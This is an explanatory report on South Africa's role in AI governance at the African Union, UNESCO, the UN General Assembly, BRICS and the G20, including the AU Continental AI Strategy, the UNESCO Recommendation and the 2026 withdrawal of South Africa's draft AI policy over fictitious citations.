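# South Africa's position on AI governance in the African Union, UNESCO and the United Nations

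## Who speaks for South Africa on AI, and in which forums

South Africa has no law on artificial intelligence (AI) and no final national AI policy, but it takes part in several international negotiations on AI governance. AI governance means the rules, standards and institutions through which governments try to steer how companies and states build and use AI. South Africa's representatives speak at the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states; at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture; and in the UN General Assembly, where all 193 UN members sit. They also work through smaller groups, including the G20 of large economies and BRICS, whose large emerging economies include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

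South Africa wants AI to serve development first, which for its officials means jobs, less poverty and a narrower gap between rich and poor countries. It also wants African states to have an equal say in writing the rules, and governments to take the main decisions through the United Nations.

South Africa has no national AI policy, so the evidence for its position is mostly speeches and interviews, and much of the reporting comes from SAnews, the government's news agency. President Cyril Ramaphosa (2025) told the UN General Assembly that South Africa's conduct abroad reflects its domestic aims of ending poverty and reducing unemployment. He applied this point to AI at a conference in San Jose, California, in November 2026, where he said that a system that does not understand isiZulu or isiXhosa "will not serve all our people equally", according to SAnews' *AI development must reflect African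 realities and languages* (2026).

The demand for an equal say is older than the AI debate. Africa has no permanent seat on the UN Security Council, the 15-member body whose decisions can bind every UN member, and South Africa has long campaigned to change that. Foreign minister Ronald Lamola raised the complaint again in his address to the General Assembly on 24 September 2026, saying Africans were growing weary of their continent "being consigned to the periphery of global governance" (SAnews, *UN reform critical to restoring trust in multilateralism*, 2026). He also called for stronger African participation in shaping AI governance (SAnews, *Inequality threatens promise of development and democracy*, 2026). *Sudáfrica reclama para África un papel en la gestión de minerales críticos* (2026), published by ABC Color from the Spanish agency EFE, reports that South Africa asked for an African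 role in defining the rules. "Equal" is a fair summary of these requests, but the officials' own words are less precise. Stronger participation could mean one vote per state or just a few more Africans on an expert panel.

Mxolisi Nkosi, South Africa's ambassador to the UN, told Molobela that the 2026 General Assembly session should produce a statement committing countries to develop a framework for global AI governance (*SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*, 2026). He did not describe what the framework should contain.

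### Three offices, two parties

The president speaks for South Africa at summits of heads of state and government. Ramaphosa made his most detailed remarks on AI at the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026. His *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth* proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for the scientific evaluation of AI.

The Department of International Relations and Cooperation, the foreign ministry, handles everyday diplomacy. Lamola has led it since July 2024. He represents South Africa among the AU's foreign ministers and delivered the country's national statement at the UN in 2026. Nkosi works under him as Permanent Representative, or ambassador, to the UN in New York. South African diplomats at Nkosi's mission follow the drafting of General Assembly resolutions paragraph by paragraph.

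Solly Malatsi, the Minister of Communications and Digital Technologies, heads the department that writes South Africa's domestic AI policy. He also represents the country at meetings of technology ministers, such as the AU's meetings on communications and the G20's group on the digital economy. He withdrew the draft national AI policy in April 2026.

These officials come from more than one party. In the May 2024 election, the African National Congress (ANC) lost the parliamentary majority it had held since the end of apartheid in 1994, and Ramaphosa formed a coalition called the Government of National Unity. He and Lamola belong to the ANC, while Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA), the ANC's main rival before the coalition. When Malatsi was appointed, Bizcommunity noted that he was the first communications minister from outside the ANC. His deputy, Mondli Gungubele, was the previous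 minister and is listed as an ANC politician in The Presidency's *National Executive of the Government of National Unity* (2024). SAnews' *President Ramaphosa makes changes to National Executive* (2026) lists the ministries affected by Ramaphosa's June 2026 reshuffle, several of them held by the DA, and neither communications nor foreign affairs is among them.

So one party conducts AI diplomacy and another drafts AI policy, though it is hard to say how much this matters in practice. In August 2026 Malatsi rejected the idea that South Africa must align with Washington or Beijing (van Rooyen, 2026, *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral*). Some five weeks later Ramaphosa took his proposal to BRICS, which includes China but not the United States. In November, however, he led a delegation to Silicon Valley that included Malatsi (Patel, 2026, *After AI policy setback,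 Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*). This looks more like seeking good relations with both countries than a quarrel between coalition partners. The practical difficulty is that foreign diplomats have no final national AI policy to consult when they want to know whether the president's proposals are settled government policy.

The Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution dates from 2019 and is made up of academics, business leaders and civil-society figures. *Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens*, by Chiwewe and Marivate, describes how it has advised the government on skills and research in AI and related technologies. Its role is advisory, and it does not negotiate for South Africa abroad.

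### How the African Union and UNESCO make texts

At the AU, a policy text usually starts with the AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat in Addis Ababa, which brings in experts to write a draft. The ministers responsible for the subject then review it. If they approve, the draft goes to the Executive Council, where the member states' foreign ministers decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority.

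African communications ministers approved the draft of the AU's non-binding Continental AI Strategy in June 2024, before Malatsi became South Africa's communications minister. The AU's Executive Council endorsed it in Accra in July, when Lamola had been foreign minister for only a few weeks. Any input South Africa had on the wording therefore came mostly under the previous cabinet.

The AU can issue regulations and directives that bind its members, but its strategies are not binding. A government that ignores a strategy faces no penalty, although it may find it harder to win AU support for projects the strategy does not cover.

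UNESCO works more slowly and gives experts a larger part. In 2019 its General Conference, a meeting of all member states held every two years, asked for a global standard on the ethics of AI. The Director-General appointed 24 experts, who wrote a first draft in 2020 after public consultations. Government delegates negotiated the draft in 2021, and the General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the UNESCO Recommendation) that November. This order matters when tracing a country's influence, because an expert can shape a text before governments negotiate it, and an expert's nationality does not make their ideas a government position.

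Under UNESCO's constitution, a recommendation needs only a simple majority and has no ratification stage, whereas a convention, which is a treaty, needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it. Member states must put a recommendation before their competent national authorities within a year and report to UNESCO on what they have done about it. A state can meet these obligations without changing its laws or policies.

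### How the General Assembly makes a resolution

In the General Assembly, one state or a small group of states writes the first draft and invites the others to informal consultations, most of them closed to the public. The lead state decides which changes to accept, which gives it far more influence than any other participant. For some drafts, the Assembly's president instead appoints two ambassadors to run the talks and find wording that everyone can accept. This is the normal method for large agreements, such as the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

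A sponsor is a state that puts its name to a draft resolution before or at adoption. Many states sign up after negotiations have ended, so a long list of sponsors is good evidence that a text is popular but shows little about who wrote it. South Africa's name on such a list shows that it publicly supported the text, but its absence shows little, because states stay off for many reasons, including a slow reply from the capital.

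Any member of the UN General Assembly can ask for a vote on a draft resolution. Each state has one vote, and a simple majority is enough except on important questions such as peace and security or the budget, which need two thirds. If nobody asks for a vote, the president of the Assembly declares the text adopted without one, and there is no record of how each state would have voted. Diplomats often call this consensus, but a government may dislike several paragraphs and stay silent because it expects to lose, or because it has already won the deletion it cared about most. Some states read out a statement after the adoption to distance themselves from particular passages. Adoption without a vote therefore does not by itself prove that the South African government supported every part of a text.

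Under the UN Charter, General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations and do not legally bind member states. But the Assembly has authority over the UN's own budget and institutions, and in August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) through resolution 79/325. African states can seek places and speaking time in these bodies, which may be worth more to a country with little power over AI companies than another statement of principles.

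The Assembly also suits South Africa's argument because Africa has more formal weight there than anywhere else in global politics. Molobela (2026) observes in *UNGA81 President Rahman calls for action to rebuild trust in UN* that all 193 members sit there on an equal footing. African countries make up more than a quarter of them.

### Negotiating in blocs

South Africa rarely negotiates alone at the UN. It belongs to the African Group, which brings together the continent's 54 UN members, and to the G77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. Members of each bloc first agree on a common position, which one country then presents for all of them. This gives a middle-sized state much more bargaining power than it would have on its own. But outsiders can seldom tell which ideas in a G77 position came from South Africa, or what it gave up to have them included.

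BRICS has no founding treaty. The country in the chair, India in 2026, prepares a declaration, and the leaders issue it once all members agree. Foreign ministers issue joint statements in the same way. In their September 2025 statement, summarised in SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025), they called for AI governance under the United Nations with meaningful participation from developing countries. This is close to South Africa's own position. Ramaphosa's 2026 proposal for a BRICS mechanism is less consistent with that position, because most countries, including most African ones, are not BRICS members.

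The G20 also works by consensus and without a treaty. Its presidency rotates each year, and the country holding it sets the agenda and leads the drafting. South Africa held it from December 2024 to November 2025, the first African country to do so. AI fell partly to the Digital Economy Working Group, which reports through the "sherpas", the leaders' personal negotiators. *South Africa advocates for a digitally inclusive future through its G20 Presidency* (Nene, 2025), written by a government communications official, lists four priorities for the group: internet access, public digital infrastructure, skills, and an ethical and inclusive AI framework. The order suggests that "development first" meant putting access, infrastructure and skills ahead of AI governance. South Africa also worked with UNESCO on a voluntary toolkit to help governments reduce inequalities connected with AI.

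A BRICS or G20 declaration is a political promise, and a country that breaks it risks only embarrassment. Binding law would require a treaty. Under South Africa's constitution, the national executive negotiates and signs treaties, and most of them bind the country only after both houses of Parliament approve. None of the AI texts from these forums has needed Parliament's approval. Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance* reports that in September 2026 Singapore raised the possibility of a UN framework convention on AI, which would be a treaty, Türkiye supported an international legal framework, and the United States warned against rules that could hold back growth. Nkosi asked for a commitment to a "framework", which could include a treaty but does not have to.

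### Timeline, 2021 to November 2026

- **2021:** Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, publishes an AI blueprint for the continent that South Africa helped to develop, as Chiwewe and Marivate recount.
- **November 2021:** UNESCO's member states adopt the UNESCO Recommendation.
- **March 2024:** The General Assembly adopts its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States led, without a vote.
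- **30 June 2024:** Ramaphosa announces the coalition cabinet, with Lamola and Malatsi in their present posts.
- **1 July 2024:** The General Assembly adopts a resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, which China led, without a vote.
- **July 2024:** The AU's Executive Council endorses the Continental AI Strategy in Accra.
- **September 2024:** UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future.
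- **December 2024:** South Africa takes over the G20 presidency for a year.
- **August 2025:** The General Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- **26 September 2025:** BRICS foreign ministers call for AI governance under the UN.
- **10 April 2026:** The government gazettes a draft national AI policy for public comment.
- **26 April 2026:** Malatsi withdraws the draft because its reference list contains fictitious sources, as SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reported.
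- **6 and 7 July 2026:** The Global Dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva.
- **13 September 2026:** Ramaphosa calls for outside checks on AI companies at the BRICS summit in New Delhi.
- **24 September 2026:** Lamola asks the General Assembly for a stronger African part in AI governance.
- **29 October 2026:** Van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, reports that the redrafted national policy is due before cabinet by March 2027.
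- **15 to 21 November 2026:** Ramaphosa leads about 300 South Africans on a visit to Silicon Valley, by the count in SAnews' *SA ready to become AI player, not just consumer* (2026).
- **23 November 2026:** Ramaphosa announces a national AI Action Plan, which Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days*, reports is due within 90 days.

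## The African Union strategy and the UNESCO recommendation

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) covers the years 2025 to 2030. It is mostly about how African countries can use AI to grow their economies and improve public services, with regulation as one part. The strategy has five focus areas: gaining the benefits of AI; reducing its risks; building capabilities such as electricity, computing, data and skills; cooperating within Africa and abroad; and attracting investment. A later chapter adds governance as a sixth. The focus areas include fifteen areas of action, which range from health and farming to technical safety standards.

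The AU planned the work in stages:

| Period | Planned work |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Preparation |
| 2025–2026 | Phase 1: governance frameworks, national AI strategies, fundraising, an AI advisory board |
| 2027 | Midterm review |
| From 2028 | Phase 2: the main projects |

Governments should therefore be writing their national AI strategies during a phase that ends in December 2026, but South Africa will not have one by then.

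The AU strategy sets out a sequence of steps for each state. A government first checks whether its existing laws, such as those on data protection or consumer rights, cover the harm that AI can do, and amends them where they fall short. Next it looks for gaps in areas such as the protection of gig workers or the approval of AI as a medical device. It then writes a national strategy after open consultation with business, academics and civil society. The AU also wants independent bodies to oversee the use of AI and offer people a remedy, and public registers of the AI systems in use. South Africa could take the first step without an AI act because it already has a data protection law, the Protection of Personal Information Act.

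Under the AU strategy, governments should also declare AI a national priority, train specialists, support start-ups and raise money domestically. The AU promises to raise funds from its members and outside partners, but the strategy's section on resources gives no figure.

Parts of the strategy resemble what Lamola and Ramaphosa argued abroad two years later. The drafters complained that rich countries host most of the talks on AI, in cities that are expensive to reach, and that many African officials lack the technical training to take part. They wanted the AU Commission to coordinate African positions before major meetings, including on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI". They also proposed an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build new large-scale AI systems that would significantly affect African societies. Few companies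 that build frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) are in Africa, so the board would have little to review unless foreign developers agreed to apply.

### South Africa's part in the drafting

The strategy goes back to 2019, when African communications ministers meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, asked for a working group on AI. The ministers approved an outline in November 2023. After online consultations in April 2024, the AU Commission wrote the full text with a task force of AU bodies, regional organisations and UN agencies.

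The acknowledgements list several dozen people, including eleven from the AU's working group on AI. They give institutions for most of them but no nationalities, and do not show whether the South African government nominated any of them.

Some of the contributors worked in South Africa. Three came from AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, which is based in Midrand. But AUDA-NEPAD answers to all the AU's members, and its staff do not represent South Africa. In 2021 the agency and an AU expert panel had published their own report on AI, which emphasized jobs, skills and infrastructure.

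Rachel Adams, another contributor, is a founder of the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation based in South Africa. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the centre credits its main African project, the African Observatory on Responsible AI, with an "influential role" in shaping policy through the AU. This is the centre's own assessment, but the AU's drafters did recommend using the observatory to help carry out the strategy. The observatory, which Canadian and Swedish development agencies have supported since 2022, is in some sense a South African success, but not one the government achieved.

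The South African state can claim more credit for the earlier "AI for Africa" blueprint, which it helped to develop through the Smart Africa alliance. The blueprint emphasised skills, infrastructure, regulation, networking, and moving AI from the laboratory to the market, all of which reappear in the AU strategy. The strategy's drafters cite the blueprint, but they also cite a 2018 African Development Bank study and the AUDA-NEPAD report, which cover many of the same topics, so the overlap is weak evidence of South African influence.

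South Africa had an interest in the result. By a count that the AU's drafters used, 726 of the more than 2,400 African organisations working on AI innovation were in South Africa, more than in any other country.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

The AU strategy draws more clearly on UNESCO, whose staff gave the Commission technical support. It recommends UNESCO's method for assessing the ethical effects of an AI system before and during its use. That method comes from the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO's member states adopted on 23 November 2021.

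The Recommendation sets out values and ten principles, including fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. Its longer policy chapters turn these into tasks for governments, such as requiring impact assessments and giving people more control over their personal data. Under the Recommendation, humans must keep final responsibility for what an AI system does, and states should not give AI systems legal personality, the status that lets a company own property or be sued.

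UNESCO's announcement, published in India Education Diary as *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, described the recommendation as an explicit ban on social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour) and mass surveillance. The recommendation's wording is that AI systems "should not" be used for these purposes, and because it is non-binding, it cannot ban them.

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, chaired the expert group that wrote the first draft (University of Pretoria, 2021). According to UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, the group's members elected her. The pandemic kept the group from meeting in person, and its members wrote their first version online in about six weeks. A later version, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), carried a notice that its contents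 did not necessarily represent the views of member states.

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African, had a leading part in drafting the UNESCO recommendation, but she did not write it for the South African government. She also links the recommendation to the African Union strategy. The World Science Forum's *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* lists her as a member of an AUDA-NEPAD roundtable on ethics in Africa.

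Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on the Recommendation, praised both Ruttkamp-Bloem and South Africa in the Mail & Guardian's *From code to cooperation* (2025). She credited Ruttkamp-Bloem with leading the drafting and said South Africa was among the first countries to implement the result. Ramos was running for director-general of UNESCO at the time and used the article to promote her candidacy, so her praise should be discounted somewhat. It was also fairly generous to say South Africa had implemented the Recommendation, because the country had joined a regional forum on it and gone through UNESCO's readiness assessment but had no AI law or finished policy.

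The forum took place in Windhoek, Namibia, in September 2022. New Era's *Forum to interrogate ethical artificial intelligence* names UNESCO and the Namibian government as the organisers. MISA's *AI Report on Southern Africa*, from a regional press-freedom group, lists South Africa as one of seven co-hosts, with Botswana, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, Zambia and Zimbabwe. All seven accepted the Windhoek Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Southern Africa. In it they called for a regional framework to coordinate how they apply the UNESCO Recommendation, and agreed to send it to ministers of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), the region's main intergovernmental body.

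The statement is one of the few AI texts in this history that the South African state put its name to as part of a small group. Its effect is less clear. In a speech to regional parliamentarians, SADC (2025) cited it alongside a digital strategy that SADC ministers approved in August 2023. That strategy includes AI pilot projects, which fall well short of a shared framework for AI ethics.

### South Africa's readiness assessment

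The Readiness Assessment Methodology is UNESCO's tool for assessing how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. UNESCO developed it at the request of member states and launched it in Prague on 13 December 2022. It is a long questionnaire in five parts, covering law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. Some answers are figures, such as how many people are online, and others are judgements about how well an institution works. A local team collects the answers, consults officials and experts, and writes a country report with recommendations, and the government decides what to do with them.

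South Africa has completed a UNESCO assessment. UNESCO appointed the observatory at the Global Center on AI Governance to run the assessment in nine countries of southern and eastern Africa. By the time of its 2024–2025 annual report, the center had finished four assessments, and the reports on South Africa and Kenya were public.

When Namibian officials launched their AI readiness assessment, Gaiseb reported in *Namibia assesses AI readiness* that a national AI strategy and an advisory council would follow. Namibia has since launched the strategy, which CIPIT, a technology-law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, discusses in *National AI Strategies for AI Governance*. South Africa has a far larger AI sector and had its assessment earlier, but it still has only a series of drafts.

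*Developing an Artificial Intelligence Maturity Assessment Framework for South Africa* (2025) is a second study with a similar name, by Germany's development agency, GIZ, and the University of the Western Cape in Cape Town. It has no formal connection with the UNESCO tool. The framework divides AI readiness into eight domains and draws on international technical standards. National departments, local governments and companies can all use it, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *South Africa’s readiness for AI integration*. The framework measures whether institutions have the skills and systems to use AI, whereas UNESCO's assessment starts from the Recommendation, an ethical text that South Africa has accepted. A high score on the framework would therefore not show that the country was following the Recommendation.

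### The AI for Africa Initiative

South Africa's G20 presidency gave it a chance to bring the AU and UNESCO work together. On 3 December 2024, in the presidency's first week, Ramaphosa announced a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. The AI for Africa Initiative followed in 2025. It is meant to widen African countries' access to computing power, training and data, in support of the Continental AI Strategy.

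The South Centre (2025), a policy research organisation that developing countries set up and run, congratulated the South African presidency, UNESCO and the AU on organising an AI for Africa conference at the end of September 2025. It credited the AU with developing the initiative. South Africa probably contributed by presenting an African plan to the world's largest economies, which the AU could not easily have done alone.

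The South Centre particularly liked the initiative's emphasis on making legal, ethical and technical rules fit together. African governments do have the problem of overlapping rules, since an AI company that moves data across a border could fall under the AU's AI strategy, its data policy framework and the digital trade protocol of the continental free trade agreement.

The AU had already planned to use its own G20 seat to find partners for AI projects. It also proposed a regional fund for responsible AI and two financing forums between 2025 and 2030 in the strategy. G20 support can help with introductions to donors, but it does not oblige any government to pay. South Africa lost control of the G20 agenda when the presidency passed to the United States in December 2025, about two months after the conference.

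### The 2024 framework

South Africa was struggling to produce an AI policy at home while it prepared to lead the G20 on AI. In April 2024 the communications department released a discussion document, which critics faulted for errors and unfinished ideas. A draft policy framework followed in mid-August, about six weeks after Malatsi became minister. It had twelve pillars and stressed "human-centred AI", which supports human decisions instead of replacing them.

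This is close in subject matter to both international texts. Human oversight is one of UNESCO's principles, and the framework's concern with training and inclusive growth could have come from the AU strategy. However, *South Africa's AI dilemma*, from the Institute for Security Studies, a think tank in Pretoria, listed a lack of alignment with the two texts among the framework's faults. The institute did not say which passages were out of line, so the criticism is difficult to test.

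The Institute for Security Studies is more convincing in its criticism of how the department developed the framework. The AU wants governments to base a national strategy on open public consultation. The institute described a top-down approach, a website that did not work properly and no clear methodology. The department never published the framework in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, and set no timetable for reviewing comments, which closed on 29 November 2024. The institute also pointed out that Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya already had AI strategies with goals and timelines.

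The department has a partial excuse in the case of the AU strategy, which the Executive Council had endorsed only about four weeks before the framework came out. The UNESCO Recommendation, however, was almost three years old. The Press Council's *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, a commentary on the framework, suggested that South Africa "could align" its rules with UNESCO's, which implies that it had not yet done so.

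### The withdrawn draft

Cabinet approved the next version, a full draft policy, for public comment on 25 March 2026. The government gazetted it on 10 April, with comments open until 10 June. Two weeks after the gazetting, the news site News24 found that several of its academic sources were fictitious. Acts Online's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026) put the number at at least six out of 67.

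Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. "The most plausible explanation is that AI-generated citations were included without proper verification," he said, according to SAnews. He said the lapse showed "why vigilant human oversight over the use of artificial intelligence is critical", much the same principle that South Africa had agreed to at UNESCO in 2021. He also promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality control. *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that by late May the department had suspended two officials as a precaution while it investigated.

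He gave a fuller account in September. In *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026), he described his side as "very, very robust" in its feedback to the department from the first draft onwards. His explanation for the failure is the headline of a second report, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026). The two statements are consistent if his office read the arguments closely but didn't check the references. They do not explain why the department's own checks failed, or why nobody caught the problem before the draft reached Cabinet.

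Malatsi told MPs in May that few people had contested the substance of the policy before its six bad citations came to light. The proposals may still be sound, but those citations leave readers unsure which proposals rested on real research.

The formal withdrawal came after the announcement. Cabinet approved it in early June, and SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) quoted a minister in the Presidency as saying that the rework would ensure the policy set national standards for the ethical use of AI. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reported that the notice is dated 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments.

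Malatsi appointed a panel of seven experts to review the policy, led by Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand. The panel includes Vukosi Marivate, who co-wrote the account of South Africa's part in the Smart Africa blueprint. It advises the department, which writes the policy. The panel's tasks include finding real sources to replace the invented ones and checking the draft against "international best practice", according to Mzekandaba. That could include the AU and UNESCO texts, but the published summary of the panel's mandate mentions neither.

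The timetable has already slipped. In May the department planned to send a new draft to Cabinet in November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, a target also reported in *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (Reuters, 2026). Malatsi hoped to have a finished policy by the end of the financial year in March 2027. *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that Cabinet is now due to receive the draft that month, and that the public will not see it until Cabinet approves it for comment. Consultation will therefore start, at best, around the time Malatsi had hoped to finish, and may well continue after the AU begins its midterm review of the continental strategy.

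Parliament knows little more than the public does about the revision of South Africa's AI policy. In November 2026 the officials rewriting the policy told a committee of MPs that they had no mandate to discuss it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI act.

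## UN General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

While South Africa drafted and withdrew its national AI policy, the UN General Assembly set up the first UN institutions devoted to AI. South Africa co-sponsored both of the Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI. Its role in the Global Digital Compact and in resolution 79/325 is harder to trace, because the G77 and China usually spoke for it.

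### The two resolutions of 2024

The United States led the talks on the March 2024 resolution, which deals mainly with safety and human rights. Mishra reports in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that the Assembly called on states and others to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. It also urged governments and companies to develop rules for safe AI, and asked members to help developing countries get fair access to the technology.

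The General Assembly adopted the resolution on artificial intelligence without a vote on 21 March. The US ambassador said her country had discussed the wording with more than 120 others, according to the UN press summary *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The summary names no South African speaker on the resolution.

South Africa was an early supporter of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an American text. The 55 original sponsors on its list included South Africa and nine other African countries. Two of South Africa's largest BRICS partners, China and India, signed later, and Russia did not sign.

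China's narrower resolution of July 2024 concerns capacity-building, which in UN usage means helping countries acquire the skills, institutions and equipment they lack. The Assembly resolved to close the AI divide between countries and to support developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation" in AI governance, according to the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI*. This is closer to South Africa's argument than most of the American resolution is.

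Yet South Africa was not one of the 28 original sponsors, half of whom were African. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) lists it among the additional sponsors, along with the United States and the United Kingdom. Its absence from the original list may reflect timing rather than a preference for Washington over Beijing. The draft is dated 25 June 2024, when South Africa was still waiting for a cabinet after the May election. Ramaphosa named one on 30 June, and the Assembly adopted the resolution the next day, again without a vote.

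By then, sponsoring the resolution carried little political risk. It had more than 140 sponsors, and China's ambassador thanked the United States for its "positive role", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The sponsor list does not show whether South Africa's delegate spoke.

### A recorded vote on military AI

In December 2025 the Assembly voted on a resolution about AI in the military domain, under which states would hold informal talks in Geneva on its opportunities and dangers. The United Nations gives the result as 167 in favour and 5 against, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, while Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. South Africa is in neither group, so it either voted in favour, which is much more likely, or was one of the 16 members that did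 not vote. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, but this time it objected that the text could lead towards a system of global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

### What developing countries got from the Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact covers AI as well as internet access, the digital economy, human rights online and data. Sweden and Zambia ran the negotiations.

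The two countries presented their first full draft on 5 April 2024. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024) has a machine-generated transcript of the meeting, where Uganda spoke for the G77. South Africa did not speak, so its requests are known only through the G77.

Uganda's delegate wanted stronger language throughout on "means of implementation", the UN's term for the money, technology and training that countries need to carry out what they have agreed. The G77 objected in particular to the draft's wording that technology transfer would be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms, which it called "unacceptable". In practice, that wording leaves the decision with the company or country that owns the technology.

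A brief by Aishwarya Narayanan for the South Centre describes the later rounds and the final text. Set beside the demands, the results were modest:

| Subject | What developing countries wanted | What UN members agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Preferential access to funding | A request that the Secretary-General develop voluntary funding options for AI capacity-building; a call for more digital spending in aid budgets |
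| Technology transfer | Firmer promises with fewer conditions | Promises of training and cooperation in a text with no legal force |
| Role of governments | Decisions among states, with the UN at the centre | New bodies inside the UN, with companies and civil society also taking part |

Developing countries lost the most on finance. The April draft had invited the Secretary-General to set up a global fund for AI and emerging technologies, open to public and private donors. By September, this had been reduced to a request for financing options.

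Britain, Canada and the European Union had all questioned the cost of the new funds and bodies or the need for them. The G77 did not defend the fund strongly at the April meeting. In its statement, it accepted new mechanisms only where they filled a gap, and mentioned the UN's shortage of cash.

Rich countries had other reasons for caution. The European Union thought some existing forums might be technically better equipped to train people in AI or develop standards. Japan warned against duplicating existing institutions while the UN was short of money. The United States asked for safeguards for intellectual property. These matter for technology transfer because companies are less likely to share a technology if they expect to lose control of it.

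Developing countries did better on the role of governments. They wanted AI governance to take place at the UN, and the Compact provided for a scientific panel, a global dialogue and a coordinating office there, despite strong resistance, particularly to the office. Rich countries also kept much of the "multi-stakeholder" approach they preferred, in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside states. Any organisation could endorse the Compact, and 315 had done so by the end of 2024.

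Alison Gillwald, head of the Cape Town research organisation Research ICT Africa, saw a "significant erosion of principles of equity, redress" in the final version of the Compact. In the same comment, in Research ICT Africa's *Harnessing global cooperation*, she described reaching any agreement at a time of such political division as perhaps a triumph. The agreement was fragile, and Narayanan notes that within months some governments were reluctant to repeat the Compact's wording in other UN resolutions.

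### Did South Africa bring Africa on board?

Research ICT Africa's *Hits and misses* credits South Africa with "a crucial diplomatic role in securing African support for the Compact". If this is right, South Africa had far more influence on the negotiations than the public record suggests.

The claim is one sentence in an article written more than a year later about a different negotiation. Research ICT Africa does not say whom South Africa persuaded or which African governments had doubts. The South Centre's account does not mention South Africa's role, and the April transcript contains no South African intervention.

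The claim could still be true. Research ICT Africa contributed to the consultations on the Compact and may have heard about private talks, and African diplomats usually settle their differences behind closed doors. But no second source corroborates the claim, and Zambia, as one of the two countries running the process, had a more obvious opportunity to win over its neighbours.

### From the Compact to Geneva

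The Compact's section on AI includes two ideas recommended by a group of experts advising the Secretary-General, a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. At the April 2024 meeting, Costa Rica's delegate welcomed both but asked who would make the decisions they were supposed to inform, a question nobody has really answered.

Costa Rica and Spain were then given the job of designing both bodies. They began work in November 2024, and the Assembly adopted their text as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. It did so without a vote, according to a list kept by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025).

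The resolution sets up a panel of 40 experts to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and a global dialogue in which governments and others discuss policy. The panel reports once a year on existing research. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules for states or companies.

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate spoke for the G77 at the adoption and said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" without giving up its main demands for capacity-building and a real role for developing countries in AI governance. The European Union was pleased because it had pressed for an independent panel and a dialogue open to groups outside government. The UN's summary names no South African speaker.

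#### The vote on the Scientific Panel

The broad agreement ended on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the experts chosen by the Secretary-General and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The US delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

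The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, citing the expert's links to state institutions. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, regretted that a vote had been held.

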